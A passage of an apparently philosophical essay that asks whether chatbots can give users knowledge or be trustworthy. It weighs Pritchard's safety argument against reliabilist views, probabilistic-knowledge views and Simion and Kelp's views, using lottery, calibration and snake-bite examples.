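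The puzzle returns in a lottery with a trillion tickets. Someone relying on the odds alone would be wrong less often than someone relying on the newspaper in the smaller lottery, yet many would still deny that the ticket holder knows the ticket lost. This supports Pritchard's claim about knowledge but not the claim about reliance. A ticket holder can sensibly plan next year's spending as if the ticket had lost, but tearing it up would be foolish because it gains nothing and gives up a small chance of a fortune.

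### Could a chatbot easily have been wrong?

The comparison with a lottery is almost literal for chatbots that draw tokens at random. A different draw of tokens would be as small a change as a different draw of lottery balls. So if a model gives the right date for a battle in 97 draws out of 100, a user who gets the right date could easily have got a wrong one.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, removes the random draw but doesn't make the answer safe. In Williamson's example, a ball is balanced on the tip of a cone. Even in a deterministic world, the ball could easily have fallen, because slightly different starting conditions would have made it fall. For a chatbot, the slight difference could be a rewording of the question.

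But a good model names the capital of France correctly in practically every draw and for every wording, so by the same test this answer is safe. To call it unsafe, Pritchard has to count the model's errors on other questions. An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports doing so. Pat pulls cards from a hat and believes whatever is on them. From one card Pat comes to believe that oranges are fruits, and from the next that America is a province of Australia. Pat doesn't know that oranges are fruits, because the same method could easily have led to a false belief. By this reasoning, a model that invents birthdays cannot be a source of knowledge about capitals.

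The result depends on what counts as the same method, which philosophers call the generality problem. "Asking a chatbot" easily leads to false beliefs, but "asking a good chatbot for the capital of a country" hardly ever does. Pritchard uses a narrow description for newspapers, which he counts as safe because of the care they take over lottery results specifically. Newspapers also print rumours and mistaken predictions, so "believing what is in the newspaper" would not be a safe method. If people may judge newspapers subject by subject, they may judge chatbots that way too, and the argument then shows only that chatbots are untrustworthy on some subjects.

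Users often can't tell whether the model is dependable on the subject they are asking about. This is a serious obstacle to warranted trust, which requires a good reason for relying on the source. But it doesn't defend Pritchard's claim about knowledge, because Pritchard doesn't require people to be able to tell which method they are using.

### Indifference to the truth

Pritchard bases the fourth premise on what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". Human experts try to be accurate even when they make mistakes, and liars try to mislead. Pritchard argues that a model that invents a source does neither, since it usually withdraws the claim as soon as a user objects. Another piece of evidence is that a model can describe one image correctly and get a second one completely wrong, even though people can't tell them apart.

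*AI and Bullshit* compares models with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, a person who doesn't care whether what they say is true. Such a person may mostly say true things, but could easily say something false if it would impress their audience more. Pritchard concludes that chatbots are not bullshitters, because they have no motives, and for the same reason doubts that "indifferent" is the right word. The paper's remaining claim is that models' outputs do not respond to how things are, because models learn from people's judgements about the world and have no contact with the world itself.

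A source can be safe, meaning it could not easily be wrong, without any concern for the truth. A good thermometer is safe because its reading depends on the temperature. For a language model, the important question is whether anything in it makes its answers depend on the facts in a similar way.

Several findings suggest that models' answers are connected to the truth, if imperfectly. Kadavath and colleagues found that models' ratings of their own answers help predict which are right, and experiments by Kumaran and colleagues suggest that confidence affects whether a model answers. The connection is far from dependable, since a model can still repeat a common misconception with complete confidence. But Pritchard says that an honest person differs from a bullshitter in having a systematic connection to the truth, even though it sometimes fails. Models have a weak connection of this kind, so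 they are not completely indifferent to the truth.

The quick retractions prove little about how a model produced its original answer. If it withdraws true answers as readily as false ones when a user objects, the retractions show how training shaped its response to objections.

### Search, abstention and checking

Pritchard's argument concerns generative models on their own, but many products combine a model with other parts, such as search. Adding search does not make the answers safe. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11 per cent of the claims in Google's AI summaries.

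Abstention helps more directly when it depends on whether repeated answers agree, because it then removes many of the answers that would have changed if the model had been sampled again. But when Kalai and colleagues tested this method, about 13 per cent of the answers that Gemini 3 Pro still gave were wrong, which is too many to meet Pritchard's standard or most people's standards.

A proof checker comes much closer to meeting that standard. If a model had drawn a different token mid-proof, the result would have been another valid proof or one the checker rejected. The user could not easily have come to believe a false theorem, provided the checker works and the formal statement is the intended one.

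Pritchard accepts that people can gain knowledge with the help of a generative model if they have independent support for its output. Someone who expects hallucinations and checks for them can form safe beliefs. Pritchard also accepts that later systems could be trustworthy if developers removed what makes current ones unsafe, but doubts that AI agents would qualify, because most descriptions treat them as extensions of generative models. A product with a built-in proof checker could count as one of these later systems or as an untrustworthy model with independent support, and users have no reason to care which.

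### Can "70 per cent likely" be safe?

A source can also make a weaker claim, such as "rain is 70 per cent likely" instead of "it will rain". A dry day refutes the second claim but not the first. In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), the philosopher Sarah Moss argues that people can know probabilistic claims like the first. On Moss's view, to believe that rain is 70 per cent likely is to be 70 per cent confident that it will rain, and this partial confidence can be knowledge just as a full belief can.

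*On Probabilistic Knowledge* (MacFarlane, 2019) examines whether a belief about probability can be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin but not looked at it, and believes that heads is 50 per cent likely. In one close possible world the coin landed tails. A sceptic can object that heads is not 50 per cent likely there, so the belief could easily have been false.

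Moss replies that the answer depends on how people describe the other world. Heads has no chance there if they describe it as the world where the coin landed tails, but is still 50 per cent likely if they describe it as the one where the toss was slightly harder. MacFarlane thinks this concedes too much to the sceptic, because a ticket holder can know that a ticket probably lost even while vividly imagining the world in which it won. He suggests that Moss should stop applying safety to claims about what is likely, since their truth depends on a person's information and not only on which world is actual. Moss would then need a different condition to rule out lucky guesses.

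Calibration could meet part of that condition. Suppose a chatbot's figure of 70 per cent is calibrated both overall and across different subjects and wordings of a question. The figure could not easily have been far off, even though any single answer could easily have been wrong. In this sense, a golfer can trust a good weather app's stated chance of rain without taking it as a promise that the morning will be dry.

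Another of Moss's examples shows why an overall success rate is not enough. At a rodeo, 60 per cent of the audience climbed over the fence to avoid paying. The organisers may be justified in being 60 per cent confident that a man called Elwood did so, but Moss denies that they *know* he is 60 per cent likely to have done so, because they can't rule out that he is an exception. Users of Flat-80, the imaginary system that attaches 80 per cent to every answer, are in the same position, because their question may be much easier or harder than average. A system needs some information about the particular answer for its stated probability to amount to knowledge in Moss's sense, and discrimination measures whether it has that information.

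### Reliabilism and functions

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces enough true beliefs compared with false ones. On this view, an accurate chatbot can justify a belief even if its answer could easily have been wrong. But a chatbot may be reliable about capitals and unreliable about birthdays, so whether a belief counts as justified depends on how broadly the process is defined. This is known as the generality problem. Reliabilists also have difficulty with the lottery. Few processes lead to the truth more often than assuming that a ticket has lost, so reliabilists must either accept that the ticket holder knows it has lost or require something more for knowledge.

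Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, takes a position between the two. Hila grants that language models reliably pass on information whose grounds people have already established, but holds that knowledge requires people to understand the grounds for a claim or, failing that, to keep evaluating the source. People who can get correct answers without effort may stop doing either. This worry would apply even to a model that was never wrong.

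In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. They do not require belief or goodwill, which they consider too closely tied to human psychology. An artefact's obligations come from its functions. Its design function is what its makers intended it to do. It may also have a function because earlier artefacts of its type did something useful, which helps to explain why people still make them. If the two functions conflict, the second takes priority.

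Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-diagnosis system whose designers left it unable to recognise simple tumours. It works as designed, but it is not trustworthy, because such systems exist to find tumours. Trustworthiness comes in degrees, and the context determines how much is enough. Answering correctly 99 times in 100 could be enough for film dates but not for drug doses. Simion and Kelp treat trustworthiness as a disposition, which concerns what something would do in normal conditions as well as what it has done, so they can also count a parachute's near misses against it.

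J. Adam Carter objected that, on Kelp and Simion's account, YouTube's recommendation system, which exists to keep people watching, would apparently count as trustworthy even if it spread conspiracy theories. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) accept that it could be trustworthy at keeping people watching, much as someone can be a trustworthy gang member. This is consistent, but it means people have to settle what a chatbot is for before they can call it trustworthy. A confident, made-up answer may succeed if the chatbot's function is to produce answers that users like, but it fails if chatbots exist because they inform people.

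Kelp and Simion also give a practical reason to favor an account on which AI can be trustworthy. They say that AI systems are much better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, and that people who don't trust these systems may refuse to rely on them and be worse off. Pritchard could reply that a system's usefulness doesn't settle what "trustworthy" means. But a definition that discouraged patients from using the more accurate diagnosis would be a bad guide to action.

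### When there is no time to check

Part of this dispute is about which words to use. Pritchard would call a chatbot that is right about 99 per cent of film dates untrustworthy, a reliabilist would call it reliable, and Simion and Kelp could call it trustworthy enough for the purpose. They can all agree on how often it is wrong, and they can also agree that someone who has to be sure should look the date up.

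Long tasks lead to a more substantial disagreement. Williamson denies that being safe means having a small risk. Someone who is safe from every possible attacker is safe from attack, but small risks from many attackers can add up to a large one. On Williamson's view, a person can therefore know the conclusion of a very long chain of reasoning even if an error somewhere along the way was likely. Even if that is right when no error occurred, a user deciding whether to give an AI agent a long task needs to know how likely an error is.

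The disagreement matters most when a lot depends on a single answer and nobody can check it. Suppose a snake has bitten a hiker, who must immediately choose between two antidotes. An app on the hiker's phone identifies the snake from a photograph and picks the right antidote for 99 victims in 100, but a slightly different camera angle would often have changed its answer. A printed guide is right for 97 in 100. Its errors are misprints on a few pages, and the hiker can't tell which. The correct pages would have been correct whatever the hiker did, so if the method is described narrowly, the guide gives knowledge to 97 hikers in 100. The app often doesn't give knowledge even when it is right. But the hiker should still use the app, because out of 10,000 hikers, only 100 would take the wrong antidote using the app, compared with 300 using the guide.

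Pritchard could accept this and say that the hiker is taking a justified gamble, not trusting the app. In that case, knowing whether a source is trustworthy doesn't settle whether to use it in an emergency. The example also assumes that the 99 per cent figure applies to this hiker. If the developers tested the app only on sharp photographs and the hiker's is blurred, the app's sensitivity to small changes suggests that its chance of being right may be far below 99 per cent, and the guide may be the better choice.
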